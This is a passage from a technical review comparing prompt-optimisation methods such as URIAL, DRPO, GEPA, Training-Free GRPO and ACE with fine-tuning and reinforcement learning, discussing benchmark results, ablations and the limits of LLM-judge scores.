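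DRPO also raised the average score of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is already tuned, from 4.14 to 4.55. GPT-4 scored 4.24 with a basic prompt. Nearly nine-tenths of GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain came from depth and engagement. On helpfulness and factuality, it only matched GPT-4.

The ablations, in which the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, suggest that the examples did most of the work:

- **System prompt.** Putting a basic system prompt in place of the optimised one lowered the base Mistral 7B from 4.06 to 4.04, Llama 2 70B from 4.23 to 4.17 and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 4.55 to 4.42.
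- **Examples.** Removing the in-context examples lowered Llama 2 70B to 3.63 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 4.34.
- **Dynamic reward.** With a fixed rubric of the benchmark's own six criteria, the tuned Mistral 7B fell from 4.06 to 4.02 if the change applied to the system prompt search, and to 3.86 if it applied to the examples.
- **Beam search.** Following only the best prompt at each step gave 4.02, compared with 4.06 for beam search.

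The paper gives no margins of error, so differences of 0.02 or 0.04 may be due to chance. Base Mistral 7B did about as well with the prompt written for Llama 2 70B (4.03) as with its own (4.06), which also suggests that tailoring the system prompt to the model added little. Choosing criteria for each query seems to have helped mainly by producing better example answers.

### A new prompt for every query

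Singla and colleagues suggest that optimising the prompt separately for each query would probably work better, but say it would take too much computation. Nakamura, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs on a Budget*, reduce that computation with heuristic-guided inference-time alignment (HIA). HIA is closer to best-of-n selection than to DRPO because it doesn't produce a reusable prompt.

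HIA is for users who want an answer with particular qualities, such as a certain level of complexity. It uses an off-the-shelf prompt writer to rewrite the user's prompt 128 times, whereas Align-Pro uses a specially trained one. Small models with 500 million weights then predict how the answer to each version would score, before any answer is generated. Only the most promising versions go to the large model, and ordinary reward models score its answers.

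In the tests, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote both the prompts and the answers. With one answer allowed per query and one quality to match, best-of-n with HIA's filter matched the target exactly 31% of the time, compared with 24% when the version was picked at random. With three qualities to match, the figures were 2.3% and 0.7%. When the target was a degree of resemblance to a Reddit political community's writing, the filter helped best-of-n but lowered beam search's success rate from 25% to 21%. The filter's advantage also shrank as the number of answers allowed rose towards 16, probably because the small models' predictions are only approximate and random choice gives more variety.

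### Is a prompt enough?

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested URIAL on MT-Bench in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). In this benchmark, GPT-4 rates a model's first answer and its reply to a follow-up, each out of ten. The team had access to the base version of GPT-4, which few outside researchers have been able to study.

| Model | First answer: base with URIAL | First answer: tuned | Follow-up: base with URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
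|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On first answers, URIAL beat tuning for only two models, Llama 2 70B and the first version of Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. Its follow-up scores were much worse, perhaps because each of its examples contains a single exchange. Extending the examples to two exchanges raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. Keeping the original examples and adding three new two-exchange ones, labelled as a separate group, raised it to 6.71. The tuned version scored 7.73.

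Some of URIAL's apparent success came from the settings used to generate text. When the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 always chose the most likely token, with a penalty for repetition, it scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. At other settings the base model did much worse, while the tuned model's quality hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues also found that most of URIAL's benefit came from its examples and that its written rules made little difference, as in the DRPO ablations.

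They then compared prompting and fine-tuning using the same examples. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the two did almost equally well on first answers with up to 50 examples, after which only fine-tuning kept improving. For Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompts, which used 20 to 30. Fine-tuning did better on follow-ups for both models, even though none of the training examples contained one. A prompt is therefore a good substitute for fine-tuning when examples are scarce and conversations are short.

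Other critics argue that alignment training adds more than style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that on tasks such as maths, gains in formatting levelled off after about 100 training examples, while reasoning kept improving with more. Style and ability are also hard to separate. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts a step-by-step layout as superficial, yet reports that it helps the model reach correct answers more consistently.

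Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to settle the dispute by measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define the task's complexity as the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target with the model's help:

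$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The program can contain a compressed prompt, compressed training data or a small set of extra weights, so all three kinds of adaptation can be measured in bits. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it.

The unadapted base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the maths benchmark GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Across the experiments, prompts worked best among the shortest programs, but their gains were generally modest, and the highest scores required more data or extra weights. Ordinary post-training, which includes alignment training, made high scores much easier to reach. The base Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits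 to reach its best GSM8K score, while the post-trained version gained little beyond 10,000 bits. Part of that difference may arise because post-training included GSM8K's training data.

These results support the claim that pretraining supplies most of what a model needs, but a prompt may not be enough to bring it out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to critics that a high enough target may always require more information. But they decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial, so their version of the hypothesis is easier to measure than to refute.

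### Newer base models

*In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) repeated the URIAL comparison on more recent models, again with just-eval-instruct and a GPT-4 judge. These are the English results, with safety scored separately.

| Model | Base, no examples | Base, URIAL | Tuned | Safety: URIAL | Safety: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 | 4.79 | 4.93 |
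| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 | 4.98 | 5.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 | 3.51 | 4.53 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 | 3.23 | 1.63 |

URIAL nearly matched the tuned version of EuroLLM 9B but fell well short of the tuned versions of both Llama models. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest that this is because the tuned Llama models were also trained on human preferences, while the EuroLLM models had only instruction tuning. A prompt may therefore replace light tuning more easily than full alignment training. The two model families also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

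In a more favourable result, *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) reports that a method needing far fewer examples matches or beats fine-tuned models. Graduate students compared 100 answers from each of two benchmarks, and their preferences agreed with the automatic scores.

Successes with newer base models are also harder to interpret. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that recent base models, such as Llama and Mistral, may have been trained on the output of other language models. If so, a base model may have learned the assistant style from chatbots' answers before anyone prompted it.

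### What a judge's score can show

To check their GPT-based judge, Lin and colleagues had people choose between pairs of answers, and these choices agreed with the judge's ratings 87.8% of the time. That is reasonable evidence that the scores track what people like in an answer, but a small gap between methods can still reverse from one evaluation to the next. Leaving out safety, Lin and colleagues scored the base Mistral 7B with URIAL at 4.58 and the tuned version at 4.38. When Singla and colleagues tested the same pair on the same queries with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the tuned version led by 3.66 to 3.56, though other settings may also have differed.

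DRPO has a further advantage on this benchmark because its search overlapped with the evaluation. Versions of GPT-4 Turbo guided the search and gave the final scores. DRPO's list of 14 criteria includes all six used by the benchmark, and its practice queries came from some of the same datasets, though none appeared in the test. Some of the gain may therefore reflect a closer fit to the judge's preferences, which a search can also exploit.

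Those preferences include style. In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) measured how much adding one in-context example changed a judge's scores for a base model. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 20 examples to be longer, friendlier and organised into an introduction, steps and a summary. The average benefit of an example rose from 0.18 to 1.02 points. Even the benefit to factuality rose, from 0.77 to 1.26. The judge's scores cannot show whether the new examples made the model's answers more accurate or only made them look more authoritative.

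There is even less evidence about harmlessness. Singla and colleagues left out the safety scores because every method did well on them, and took this as a sign that prompting can make models very safe. But when nearly every method scores well, the scores can't show which is safer. High scores also don't carry over to every setting. Ponce and Etchegoyhen found that URIAL's safety score for Llama 3.1 8B dropped by 1.24 points in Spanish. The benchmark also tests only single requests, so it doesn't show whether the model would still refuse if a user kept pressing over several turns.

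## GEPA compared with reinforcement learning

Singla and colleagues compared DRPO with models that other developers had tuned on different data. Agrawal and colleagues instead compared their prompt search method, GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), with reinforcement learning on the same model and training questions. GEPA performed better on average and used far fewer rollouts. It creates new prompts from old ones, which it selects using a rule named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

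GEPA can optimise systems made of several modules, each of which calls the target model with its own prompt. A question-answering system might have one module that writes a search query, another that summarises the documents found, and a third that writes the answer. A candidate is a set of prompts, one for each module, or a single prompt if the task needs only one call.

### One round of the search

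The pool of candidates starts with only the seed prompts, which GEPA scores on every validation example. It then repeats these steps until its budget of rollouts runs out:

1. Pick a candidate from the pool to be the parent.
2. Pick one module, taking the modules in turn.
3. Run the parent on three training examples. Record the module's inputs, reasoning and outputs, the score, and any written feedback.
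4. Show these records and the module's current prompt to the prompt writer, which writes a new prompt for that module.
5. Run the revised candidate on the same three examples, and discard it unless it scores higher than its parent.
6. Add a successful revision to the pool and score it on every validation example.

GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score. Testing a revision takes six rollouts, but accepting one takes 45 to 300 more, depending on the size of the benchmark's validation set, so GEPA uses most of its rollouts for validation.

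The prompt writer's instructions encourage long, specific prompts. The writer must work out a detailed description of the task, include any strategy that seems to generalise, and record "all niche and domain specific factual information", because the target model may not have that information later.

The written feedback in step 3 comes from what Agrawal and colleagues call a feedback function. An ordinary metric $\mu$ compares an output $y$ with the reference information $m$ and returns a number. The feedback function also returns text:

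$$\mu_f(y,m) = (\text{score},\ \text{feedback text}).$$

The text is often a by-product of scoring, such as the compiler's error message for code that fails.

In a preliminary experiment on code for AMD's AI chips, the feedback function used error messages to look up relevant pages of the technical manuals. GPT-4o's code used 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average after up to ten rounds of correction. A single prompt from GEPA raised this to 26.85%. The prompt was tested on the same tasks GEPA had used to optimise it, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on new ones.

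### Choosing which prompt to revise

The simplest rule is greedy selection, which always revises the candidate with the best average. Its weakness is that a good early candidate can take up the whole search. GEPA also looks at which candidate does best on each validation example. In this invented case, three candidates have answered four examples:

| Candidate | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Mean |
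|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0.75** |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

Greedy selection would revise only A. Beam search with a width of two would keep A and B. Both methods would drop C, even though only C solves the fourth example and its prompt may contain something the others lack.

GEPA first finds the best score on each example and lists the candidates that reached it: A and B on the first two, A on the third and C on the fourth. It then removes any candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. A dominates B, so B goes. The candidates left form the Pareto frontier. If $S_k[i]$ is candidate $k$'s score on example $i$, the chance that GEPA picks $k$ as the next parent is

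$$P(k) = \frac{f(k)}{\sum_j f(j)}, \qquad f(k) = \#\{\,i : S_k[i] = \max_j S_j[i]\,\}.$$

A is best on three examples and C on one, so GEPA picks A three times in four and C one time in four. C would not be chosen if the search ended now, because the final choice depends on the average, but it stays in the pool as a possible parent of a better prompt.

An optional step, Merge, combines two candidates from different branches of the search. The two must share an ancestor, score at least as well as that ancestor, and have improved different modules. If one branch has rewritten the query prompt and the other the summary prompt, the merged candidate gets both new prompts. If both branches have changed the same module, the merged candidate takes the version from the higher-scoring candidate. The conditions for merging seldom hold, and Agrawal and colleagues allowed at most five merges per run.

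### From one line to a procedure

HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The system searches with the original question and summarises what it finds. A second module then writes another query to find what is missing. This module's seed prompt was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

The prompt that GEPA produced for GPT-4.1 Mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, is about a page long. It explains that the first search used the original question and usually covers only one of the things the question depends on, so the new query should look for a connected article that the first search missed, not paraphrase the question. For example, if the summary has the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the new query should be "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

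With GEPA's prompts, the system's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 38% to 69%. Much of the new text explains the module's job. The seed prompt had left this out, including the fact that a search has already taken place. An engineer who knew the system could have written much of this explanation by hand, so some of the gain reflects how little the seed prompt contained. The new text describes a procedure for one step of one system, unlike the general habits that Melcer and colleagues found in their optimised prompts.

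### Results against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues used HotpotQA and five other benchmarks: HoVer (finding the articles needed to check a claim), IFBench (obeying exact constraints on the output), PUPA (getting help from an outside model without leaking the user's personal information), and two sets of maths problems, AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math.

"GEPA: Reflective Prompt Evolution Can Outperform Reinforcement Learning" compares GEPA with GRPO and with MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimiser at the time. MIPROv2 drafts several instructions for each module and collects worked examples from successful runs. It then uses Bayesian optimisation to choose among the combinations. A statistical model predicts which ones will score well, the search tests some of them, and the results update the model. MIPROv2 can include the examples in the final prompt, whereas GEPA optimises only the instructions.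 GEPA had roughly the same number of rollouts as MIPROv2 on each task, and GRPO had 24,000.

These are the test scores for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with eight billion weights:

| Benchmark | Seed prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA with Merge | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 | **64.33** | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | **38.61** | 28.23 | 3,593 |
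| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | **52.33** | 51.67 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | **91.85** | 86.26 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | **38.00** | 20.00 | 32.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | **51.95** | **51.95** | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | **54.85** | 52.40 | 3,936 |

In the published version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA outperformed GRPO by 6 percentage points on average, and by up to 19, while using up to 35 times fewer rollouts.

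HotpotQA and HoVer, the two tasks that involve searching for documents, account for more than nine-tenths of GEPA's total lead over GRPO. On the other four tasks, GEPA was ahead by less than a point on average. Its lead on LiveBench-Math amounts to less than one question. GRPO's six-point win on AIME-2025 is also small, since the test has 30 problems with five attempts at each, and six points equals nine of the 150 attempts.

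The figure of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts, then continued to 3,593 without finding a better one. The comparison is uneven because it sets those 678 rollouts against GRPO's full budget of 24,000. Comparing full budgets, GEPA still used between 3 and 13 times fewer rollouts.

GEPA matched GRPO's best validation score early on every task, within 243 to 1,179 rollouts, most of them used for validation. On one task it needed only six training rollouts, enough to test one revision, so a single rewrite of the prompt matched GRPO's best score.

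Merge lowered Qwen3-8B's score on IFBench to 28.23, well below the seed prompt's score. GEPA returns the candidate with the best validation average, so the merged prompt must have done at least as well as the seed on the validation examples. But IFBench tests the model on kinds of constraint that don't appear in the training or validation data, and the merged prompt's validation performance evidently didn't carry over to them.

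### Other optimisers and other models

OpenAI doesn't release the weights of GPT-4.1 Mini, so on that model Agrawal and colleagues could compare GEPA only with other prompt optimisers. They ran TextGrad and Trace, a related framework, with the same seed prompts, data and scoring as GEPA. The table shows the average over the six benchmarks.

| Method | Average score | Gain over seed |
|---|---|---|
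| Seed prompt | 53.03 | |
| Trace | 56.30 | 3.27 |
| MIPROv2, instructions only | 57.14 | 4.11 |
| MIPROv2 | 58.67 | 5.64 |
| TextGrad | 59.14 | 6.11 |
| GEPA, prompts written for Qwen3-8B | 62.03 | 9.00 |
| GEPA | 65.22 | 12.19 |
| GEPA with Merge | **66.36** | **13.33** |

GEPA improved on the seed prompt on all six tasks, including a rise from 49.33 to 59.33 on AIME-2025. The six searches cost $86 in total. Merge helped here, although it had hurt Qwen3-8B. Both models used the same settings for when to merge, and Agrawal and colleagues suspect that these suited only one of them.

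The prompts in the sixth row came from a search that used Qwen3-8B as both target model and prompt writer. GPT-4.1 Mini then used them unchanged. They produced about three-quarters of the gain that GEPA achieved when it optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini directly, and they scored higher than the prompts from every other optimiser in the table. About half of the transferred gain came from HotpotQA, where the prompts explain how the system works, which is useful to any model. APE's best phrase for one model, though, had scored below "Let's think step by step" on another. Trained weights can't be transferred this way, because Qwen3-8B's weight changes have no counterpart in GPT-4.1 Mini.

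To test the Pareto rule, Agrawal and colleagues changed only how the loop selected parents. They used Qwen3-8B on the four non-maths benchmarks.

| Rule for choosing the parent | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt, no search | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | 48.84 |
| Always the best candidate | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | 54.89 |
| Beam search, four candidates | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | 53.95 |
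| Pareto frontier | **62.33** | **38.61** | **52.33** | **91.85** | **61.28** |

In one run, greedy selection found an improvement on its first attempt, then used the rest of its budget revising that candidate without improving it further. Pareto selection spread its revisions over several branches. The paper reports no margins of error for these scores, but Pareto selection scored highest on all four tasks, by an average of more than six points.

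### Was GRPO a strong opponent?

On HotpotQA, GRPO gained one point, or three questions out of 300. On IFBench, the trained model scored lower than the original model. These results could mean that the tasks are hard to learn from a score alone, or that the training run was too short or badly set up.

Several details suggest that GRPO could have done better. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Their own run had 500 steps, each with 12 answers to each of four questions, and according to the appendix, it accumulated gradients over 20 steps before each update. If those are the same steps, the weights changed only 25 times. The researchers did, however, try several values for the learning rate and other settings by hand.

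GRPO also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. LoRA saves computing resources and is common in reinforcement learning, but it restricts how the model can change. Agrawal and colleagues tested full fine-tuning on one task, a simplified version of HoVer with two searches, and found a similar gap in GEPA's favour. This makes LoRA a less likely explanation for the HoVer result, though it may still have affected the results on the other five tasks.

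The starting scores are uncertain too. Chen (2026) repeated the GEPA experiments in *Simplicity Goes Far*, and Qwen3-8B scored 47.33 on AIME-2025 with no optimisation, higher than its score after either GEPA or GRPO in the original paper.

### The value of written feedback

GEPA and GRPO also received different information. On HotpotQA, GEPA's feedback function named the documents the system still had to find at each stage. On IFBench, it listed which constraints the answer had met and which it had broken, and on PUPA it gave separate scores for quality and privacy. GRPO received only the final score. The experiment therefore compares prompt search with text feedback to weight training without it, and either difference could explain the gap.

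Text can carry much more information than a score. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, point out that a right-or-wrong reward supplies a single bit per rollout. More exactly, one bit is the maximum. If the model succeeds with probability $q$, the average information in each reward is

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

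A pass/fail reward carries one bit of information per rollout when the model is right half the time, and only 0.29 bits when it is right 5% of the time. 24,000 rollouts therefore provide at most three kilobytes, about as much as a page of plain text. Graded scores carry somewhat more.

The content of the text matters more than its length. A score of zero on HotpotQA could result from a bad query, summary or final answer, but feedback that names a missing article points to the query. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the feedback reveals the best action whatever the learner did. The learner can then take that action without estimating the reward for every alternative.

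The results fit this explanation. GEPA's largest leads over GRPO, 19 and 14 points, came on the two tasks where the feedback named missing documents. Agrawal and colleagues describe no special feedback for the maths benchmarks, and there GEPA lost one comparison and barely won the other. However, the document-search systems also have more modules, and so more prompts to improve. Written feedback also doesn't explain GEPA's lead over TextGrad, which received feedback too, though not separately for each module.

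Written feedback can also help to train a model's weights. Song and colleagues let a model answer, receive a critique and answer again, then train it to give the improved answer at the first attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a similar idea. The model rereads its own attempt along with the feedback, and training moves its original predictions towards those it makes after seeing the feedback. The paper reports that this needs fewer samples than GRPO on reasoning tasks, even where the environment gives only a score. A method of this kind would be a fairer comparison for GEPA.

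### Learning quickly and reaching the highest score

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) argues that comparisons of prompting and reinforcement learning should distinguish how efficiently a method searches from what behaviour it can reach. For example, GEPA could need fewer rollouts to make its first gains but still level off sooner.

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), which Agrawal co-wrote, found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen3-8B more than GEPA did on two tasks. The paper is mainly about training prompts and weights together, but it also tested each method separately. On CodeIO, which involves predicting a program's output, GEPA raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 41.4%. On a hard version of HoVer, GEPA raised accuracy from 2.6% to 10.1%, and reinforcement learning raised it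 to 19.7%. On both tasks, the prompt alone achieved about two-fifths of the gain from training the weights.

This reverses the original result on HoVer, but the problems were harder. The reinforcement learning also used a relative of GRPO and ran for much longer. By the point of comparison on CodeIO, it had used about 280,000 rollouts, nearly 12 times as many as GRPO used in the original experiment. A longer prompt search might have closed some of the gap. Still, Tiwari and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt or other context usually can't match the gains from changing the weights.

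Another experiment shows why text feedback helps at the start of training. The untrained model almost never succeeded at the task, which was to find a path between two points in a network. With reinforcement learning alone, rewards stayed near zero for about 250 steps, because a group of answers that all fail gives the model nothing to learn from. When reinforcement learning was combined with GEPA, the model began to earn rewards after about 50 steps, because the feedback showed where each path went wrong. The early prompts solved only a few problems, but the weight updates could build on those successes.

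The evidence therefore favours GEPA when only a few thousand rollouts are available and the feedback is informative. Reinforcement learning can perform better on at least some tasks, given hundreds of thousands of rollouts and access to the model's weights.

### What the prompt writer should read

If GEPA's advantage comes from reading transcripts, its results should depend on which transcripts the prompt writer reads. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) tested this with a search modelled on GEPA, using Qwen3.5-9B as both target model and prompt writer. Each search ran for 20 rounds. In each round, the target model answered 20 training examples using the parent prompt, and the prompt writer wrote five revisions of that prompt, each usually based on three examples.

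They compared nine strategies on five benchmarks. These are the average gains on the test sets for six of them:

| What the prompt writer saw | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Only failures | **8.0** |
| A balanced mix of failures and successes | 7.5 |
| A random sample of transcripts | 3.6 |
| No transcripts, but tests on three examples chose the revision | 4.5 |
| No transcripts, and no such tests | 1.4 |
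| A random sample, with a judge choosing the revision | 2.2 |

Showing only failures gave the best results, but most of that gain came from LiveBench-Math, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. The average gain over the other four benchmarks was about 1.5 points. Better mathematics may explain only part of the LiveBench-Math gain. Zhou and Cheng counted any answer that exceeded the length limit as a failure, so a prompt that made the model finish in time would also have raised the score.

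The fourth row gives some reason to doubt that these searches work because the prompt writer reads transcripts. A prompt writer that saw only the task description and the current prompt did slightly better than one that read a random sample of transcripts, as long as the search tested its revisions. The difference is too small to mean much, since the unchanged seed prompt scored 65.3% on the GPQA science questions in one set of three evaluations and 66.4% in another. Zhou and Cheng also ran each search only once per benchmark, with one model, and studied only single prompts. Transcripts may be more useful in a system with several modules, where the prompt writer has to work out which step failed.

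Another comparison of two strategies tested GEPA's instruction to record specialised facts. Telling the prompt writer to include such facts, rather than forbidding them, raised the score on HotpotQA by 6.2 points but lowered it on a set of olympiad maths problems by 2.2. The average gain was 0.9 points.

On some benchmarks, validation scores were a poor guide to test scores. On IFBench, the nine strategies gained an average of 10.7 points on the validation set but only 2.9 on the test set. On GPQA, eight strategies found a prompt that beat the seed by four to seven points on the validation set, but all eight prompts did worse than the seed on the test set.

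## Collecting lessons from past attempts: Training-Free GRPO and ACE

GEPA replaces a module's whole prompt at each revision, so an earlier detail is lost unless the prompt writer copies it into the new version. Other methods keep a list of separate lessons and edit them one at a time. The target model reads the list with every new task.

### Comparing answers in words

Training-Free GRPO borrows GRPO's idea of comparing several answers to the same question, but it records the result as text. Cai, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, start with an empty list of lessons, which they call experiences. In their maths experiments, one step covers 100 problems:

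1. The target model attempts each problem five times, with the current lessons in its prompt.
2. The software scores each attempt as right or wrong.
3. If a problem has both right and wrong attempts, the same model summarises each one, noting which lessons it used and where it went wrong.
4. The model compares the five summaries, explains why some attempts succeeded and others failed, and proposes changes to the lessons.
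5. The model reviews the proposals from all the problems together, then adds, modifies, merges or deletes lessons.

Three steps over the same 100 problems make 1,500 attempts. In place of GRPO's numerical advantage $\hat{A}_i$, each mixed group of $G$ attempts produces a piece of text:

$$A_{\text{text}} = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{extract}},\, q,\, s_1,\dots,s_G,\, \mathcal{E}).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the language model, $p_{\text{extract}}$ is the instruction to extract a lesson, $q$ is the question, $s_1$ to $s_G$ are the summaries and $\mathcal{E}$ is the current list.

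Ordinary GRPO uses an answer's advantage to adjust the probability of every token in it, including tokens that didn't affect the result. Training-Free GRPO instead tries to explain in words which step made the difference. The explanation may be wrong, and unlike a numerical advantage, it doesn't set how strongly the target model's behaviour will change.

In one test problem, the model had to find a length in a diagram of two rectangles. Without lessons, it placed one rectangle on the wrong side of a line and answered about 106.9. With lessons, it placed the rectangle correctly and reached an equation with two solutions, 104 and 294. One lesson was to check that points lie on a segment and not on its extension. This check ruled out 294 and left the correct answer, 104.

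### A strong frozen model against smaller trained ones

Cai and colleagues tested the lessons on two years of AIME, a US maths competition, and averaged the results of 32 attempts at each problem. All the models in this table could run code. ReTool and AFM are systems that other researchers trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Method | Learning cost | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
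| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | No lessons | | 80.0% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Training-Free GRPO | $18 | **82.7%** | **73.3%** |
| Qwen3-32B | No lessons | | 29.1% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Training-Free GRPO | $4 | 33.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No training | | 29.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ReTool | $10,000 | 67.0% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AFM | $10,000 | 66.7% | 59.8% |

Cai and colleagues emphasise that an $18 method beat two systems that cost $10,000 to train. But the method used DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a model with 671 billion weights that already beat both systems before it received any lessons. Lessons added 4.4 and 5.9 points to Qwen3-32B, which is the same size as the trained models, while ReTool's training added 37.4 and 26.2 points to a different model with similar starting scores. The results are a good argument for giving lessons to a strong model instead of fine-tuning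 a weak one, but they don't show that lessons can replace weight training on the same model.

The lessons' usefulness seems to depend on the attempts. When DeepSeek wrote the same number of lessons without attempting the problems, it scored 67.3% on AIME 2025, slightly below its score with no lessons. It scored 69.3% with only one attempt per problem, and so nothing to compare, and 68.9% with five attempts but no answer key. The test is so small that the gaps between these three variants mean little, but all three scored well below the full method's 73.3%.

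### ACE's playbook and the danger of rewriting

Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) builds a longer list, called a playbook, for agents and specialised fields. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) divides the work into three roles, all filled by the same model in the main experiments. The generator attempts a task using the playbook and points out which entries helped or misled it. The reflector draws lessons from the attempt and any feedback. The curator turns those lessons into short new entries.

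Each playbook entry has an identifier and counts of how often it was marked helpful or harmful. An ordinary program merges in new entries and removes near-duplicates, so a language model never has to rewrite the whole playbook.

This design responds to a failure Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method, has a model rewrite its entire memory after new tasks. In one run on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory.

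That is a single case, but an ablation of ACE supports the same conclusion. On AppWorld's standard test, the agent completed 63.7% of tasks with no playbook, 67.3% with a playbook but no item-by-item updates, and 76.2% with those updates. Most of ACE's gain therefore depended on updating the playbook item by item.

The next table gives the main results with DeepSeek-V3.1. In FiNER, the model sorts financial terms into 139 categories, and in Formula, it does financial calculations. The AppWorld figure is the average of four scores from its standard and harder tests.

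| Method | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 42.4% | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| GEPA | 46.4% | 73.5% | 71.5% |
| ACE without correct answers | 57.2% | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| ACE with correct answers | **59.4%** | **78.3%** | **85.5%** |

Detailed knowledge of software or accounting rules helps with these tasks. Zhang and colleagues say that short instructions often work better for tasks such as HotpotQA, on which GEPA made its largest gain over GRPO.

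ACE also needs reliable feedback. In AppWorld, feedback on whether the agent's code ran helps the reflector even without the correct answers. FiNER provides no such feedback. When ACE updated its playbook during the FiNER test without access to the correct answers, accuracy fell to 67.3%, lower than with no playbook.

### Lessons that do harm

*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that ACE can write a harmful playbook even with feedback. Qwen3.8-27B built three playbooks from the same AppWorld tasks in different orders, and the reflector saw the result of every unit test. The agent scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with these playbooks, compared with 78.4 without one. When the reflector saw only whether each task passed, all three playbooks lowered the score, one of them by 69.6 points.

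Some of the harm came from rules that sounded careful. One told the agent always to give a non-empty answer when marking a task complete, but many tasks call for no answer. With such rules in the prompt, the agent answered 69.0% of the tasks that called for no answer, compared with 37.5% without them. The reflector had tagged this rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. Its input showed that the agent had followed the rule, but not how the agent would have done without it.

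Pham and colleagues make that comparison with a randomised experiment. They sort the lessons into eight blocks and flip a coin for each block on each practice task to decide whether to include it. The effect of block $j$ is

$$\theta_j = \mathbb{E}[y \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid z_j = 0],$$

where $y$ is the agent's score on a task and $z_j$ is 1 if the prompt included the block and 0 if it didn't. They keep the blocks with positive effects, up to a length limit. They then test the shortened playbooks, the full playbooks and no playbook on fresh practice tasks, and use whichever does best.

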